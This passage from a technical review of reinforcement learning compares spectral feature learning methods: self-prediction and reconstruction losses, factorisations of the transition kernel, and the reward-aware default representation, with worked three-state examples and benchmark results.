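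When TD learning also trains the features, Voelcker and colleagues instead expected self-prediction to work better than reconstruction. Suppose the reward is a combination of a few eigenvectors of P^π, no more than the number of features. Features that span those eigenvectors can represent the value function exactly, and they are also a resting point for self-prediction because they span an invariant subspace. In the three-state row with the reward in the middle, for example, features that span the constant and the third eigenvector do both, whereas the top two eigenvectors would give every state the same value. Reconstruction pulls the features toward the top singular vectors, and if these miss an eigenvector that the reward needs, training on the combined loss cannot settle on exact values. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a good joint resting point exists for self-prediction but leave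 open whether it is stable.

#### Distracting inputs

They model a distraction as a second process that runs alongside the first and does not affect the reward. The transition matrix of the pair is the Kronecker product of the two processes' transition matrices, so each of its eigenvalues is the product of one eigenvalue from each matrix.

This can push useful features out of the top eigenvectors. Put a lamp next to the three-state row, and let it keep its current setting with probability 0.95 at each step. The lamp's own eigenvalues are 1 and 0.9, and the top of the combined spectrum becomes

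- constant: 1
- lamp on or off: 0.9
- slope along the row: 0.5
- slope times lamp: 0.45

A critic with two perfectly spectral features would represent the lamp but not the walker's position. With the reward on the right and γ = 0.9, it would predict a value of 3.33 in every state. If the lamp instead took a random setting at each step, its second eigenvalue would be 0, and the critic's two features would still include the slope over positions. Spectral features can therefore be poor ones, and slow distractions should do more harm than noise.

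#### Results in five small games

Voelcker and colleagues tested their predictions by training DQN with 30 seeds on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. To test an auxiliary loss alone, they kept the TD gradient from reaching the hidden layers, so that TD trained only the value head.

| Change | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add a loss to TD | self-prediction helps more than reconstruction | it did in three of five games |
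| Train features on the loss alone | reconstruction does better | clearly better; self-prediction learned nothing relevant in several games |
| Multiply the observation by a random binary matrix | self-prediction suffers less | all agents suffered; self-prediction recovered more in two games |
| Add channels of random noise | little harm | a small advantage for self-prediction in some games |
| Add two copies of the game Freeway, played at random | more harm; self-prediction copes better | much more harm, and no clear advantage for any loss |

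The most informative runs are those in which the loss alone trained the features, because a theorem links that loss to the top eigenvectors and the reward played no part in training the features. In several games, the resulting features were of little use to the agent. Either the networks did not learn the top eigenvectors, or the agent needed different features. In both cases, a higher score is weaker evidence that the features are spectral. Self-prediction did well mainly when combined with TD, but then the reward also shapes the features, and the linear theory allows them to converge to eigenvectors other than the top ones.

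Reconstruction did surprisingly well in Seaquest, the game with the sparsest reward. It did much better alone than combined with TD, and about as well as self-prediction combined with TD. A TD loss may hurt the features more than it helps them when reward is rare, but the evidence for this comes from only one game.

The random binary matrix hurt every agent in the games, plain DQN most, even though in the linear theory an invertible change of observations leaves the resting points of TD and self-prediction unchanged as functions of the state. Voelcker and colleagues attribute the harm partly to the convolutional layers, which rely on neighbouring pixels being related. They did not compute how their distractions changed the top eigenvectors. The greater harm from the copies of Freeway is therefore consistent with the lamp example, but it could also come from the network having more structure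 to ignore.

### Factorising the transition kernel

Some methods called "spectral" have little to do with the eigenvectors of P^π. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, survey and benchmark a family of methods that factorise the transition kernel, the probability of each next state given a state and an action. They look for features φ and μ and a vector θ such that

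P(s' | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s') and r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ.

Substituting both into the Bellman equation gives, for any policy π,

Q^π(s, a) = φ(s, a)·[θ + γ Σ μ(s')V^π(s')],

where Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following π. Only the bracket depends on the policy. The same features can therefore express the action values of every policy, which is the main attraction of the method. Eigenvectors of P^π change when the policy does.

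The three-state row shows how different the two decompositions are. The walker has two actions, left and right, which always succeed unless a wall blocks them. The kernel is a matrix with six rows, one per state-action pair, and three columns, one per next state. Exactly two state-action pairs lead to each next state, so the columns are perpendicular and have the same length, and all three singular values equal √2. The factorisation therefore doesn't rank any function above another, and its features only record which state comes next. If the walker picks actions at random, P^π still has the eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and −1/2, which rank the constant above the slope.

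The features also encode the reward by design. In the row with a reward of 1 in the right-hand state, stepping right from the left end and stepping left from the right end both lead to the middle, but only the second earns a reward. Features that encode only the next state cannot represent this difference, so φ needs an additional feature. The algorithms of Gao and colleagues therefore include a loss for predicting the reward.

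One study tested four spectral methods on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. Each method used the same tuned version of TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, with the same settings for every task. The agent observed the robot's joints and position directly in 27 tasks, each run five times, and observed images in eight others. On the 27 tasks, the spectral methods consistently outperformed plain TD3, especially with complex bodies such as a dog, which takes 223 numbers to describe. With images, the two best methods matched or exceeded leading agents that plan or train with a learned model of the environment, and they took much less time to train.

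This is good evidence that learning about transitions helps a critic. One of the baselines, TD7, also adds representation learning to TD3 but did not consistently improve on it, so adding any extra loss was probably not enough. However, of the four methods, Speder generally did worst, even though it learns a finite linear factorisation and is the closest to the literal decomposition. The two best methods use a more flexible, energy-based model and train some of its parameters on the critic's own loss.

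Two ablations support the rival explanations. Gao and colleagues add noise to the training data, and removing it drastically reduced the performance of CTRL-SR, one of the best methods. They explain that without the noise the contrastive task is too easy and the features collapse, so regularisation was essential in this case. In the second ablation, they let the critic's loss also train the representation networks, which normally receive no gradient from the critic. This improved performance on every task they tried. They suggest that a finite factorisation leaves out directions that the value function needs. This fits the theory for a single reward, in which training on the reward adds the missing direction V^π.

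### A spectral representation that contains the reward

An agent can also build the reward into the matrix whose eigenvectors it uses. Piray and Daw proposed such a matrix, the default representation, in a neuroscience study. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, develop it for reinforcement learning. They assume that every non-terminal state has a negative reward and that there is no discount. The agent also pays a penalty for departing from a default policy d, such as moving at random, and a number b sets the size of this penalty. The default representation is

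Z = [diag(exp(−r/b)) − P^d]^(-1),

where diag places one number per state on the diagonal. Its entry for s and s' adds up all paths from s to s', weighting each by its probability and by exp(total reward/b). The successor representation weights each path by its probability and by γ to the power of the number of steps. In the default representation, the reward does the work of the discount, and a path through costly states counts for less.

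#### When the eigenvectors agree

If the reward is the same negative number everywhere, exp(−r/b) is a constant c greater than 1, and P^du = λu implies

Zu = u / (c − λ).

The default representation then has the same eigenvectors as the successor representation of the same policy, and when both matrices are symmetric, ordering the eigenvectors by eigenvalue gives the same order for both. On the three-state row with c = 2, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.67 and 0.40, compared with 10, 1.82 and 0.69 for the successor representation at γ = 0.9. Tse and colleagues prove the general result.

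In an environment without terminal states, the successor representation and the matrix diag(exp(−r/b)) − P^d have all the same eigenvectors only if the reward is constant. The constant vector is always an eigenvector of the successor representation. Multiplying the vector of ones by diag(exp(−r/b)) − P^d gives exp(−r(s)/b) − 1 in state s, so the constant vector is an eigenvector of this matrix only if the reward is the same in every state.

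The top eigenvectors of Z and the successor representation differ, for example, when b = 1 and the three states have rewards −0.69, −0.69 and −2.30. The exponentials exp(r) are then 1/2, 1/2 and 1/10, and the top eigenvector of Z is (1, 0.63, 0.04), whereas that of the successor representation is still (1, 1, 1). The entry for the low-reward state on the right is almost zero. In the earlier example, an absorbing goal in the same place produced a nearly identical eigenvector, (1, 0.62, 0), because in both cases few of the weighted paths continue past the right-hand state. So a feature can be an exact eigenvector and still show where the reward is low, but its shape alone may not show whether low reward or the end of an episode produced it.

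#### Avoiding costly states

Tse and colleagues tested the default and successor representations in four grid worlds where each step gives a reward of −1, stepping on a red tile gives −20, and the shortest path to the goal crosses red tiles. They computed the top eigenvector e of each matrix in advance and gave a Q-learning agent the additional reward γe(s') − e(s) for moving from s to s'. Over 50 runs, agents with the default representation's eigenvector earned significantly more reward than agents with the successor representation's eigenvector or with no additional reward. Without red tiles, the two representations performed about equally well. They used b = 1.3, so in the default representation an ordinary step multiplies a path's weight by 0.46, while a red tile multiplies it by about 0.0000002 and is therefore nearly equivalent to a wall.

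Richer gradients and preserved rank cannot explain this difference, because the agent learned a table of values and the eigenvectors were fixed before training. The experiment therefore links performance to the shape of the eigenvectors more closely than any of the deep-network experiments do. But it only tests how useful the eigenvectors are once computed. An ordinary critic does not train on Z, so the result is no evidence that its features would take this form.

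The same eigenvectors can also direct exploration. Tse and colleagues had an agent repeatedly gather data, learn the representation and train an option that follows the representation's top eigenvector. The agent avoided low-reward regions better with the default representation than with the successor representation, but it visited slightly fewer states, partly because it had to take detours. Agents that combined this exploration with Q-learning collected reward sooner.

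Another exploration method gives the agent a bonus based on the norm of a state's row in the matrix, without using eigenvectors. While the agent is still learning the matrix, this norm gives an estimate of how often the agent has visited the state. The next table shows the average total reward, in thousands, over 100 runs in two standard problems, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. Sarsa is a basic TD method for learning action values.

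| Agent | RiverSwim | SixArms |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa alone | 25 (0.8) | 265 (157) |
| Sarsa with a bonus from the successor representation | 1,206 (566) | 1,066 (2,708) |
| Sarsa with a bonus from the default representation | 2,964 (252) | 3,518 (4,571) |

The default representation did significantly better in RiverSwim, but the intervals for SixArms are too wide to show which was better. Because the bonus depends on norms, even the RiverSwim result is not evidence about the eigenvectors.

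#### Changing the goals

For transfer, Tse and colleagues used a four-room environment with four goals and changed the reward at each goal. In the setting with the penalty, the optimal values of the non-terminal states satisfy

exp(V*/b) = Z_N P_T exp(r_T/b),

where Z_N is the part of Z for non-terminal states, P_T contains the default policy's transition probabilities from those states into the goals, and r_T lists the goals' rewards. Only the last factor changes when the goals' rewards do. An agent that has learned the product of the first two factors can therefore compute the new optimal values immediately. In the experiment, this worked better than successor features, which guarantee only a policy at least as good as those the agent already knows. The values are optimal for the problem that includes the penalty, so the resulting policy still balances reward against staying close to the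 default.

The method fails if the reward changes in a non-terminal state, because Z_N depends on those rewards and the agent has to relearn it. For a fixed policy, the successor representation does not depend on the reward, so it remains valid when the reward changes in any state.
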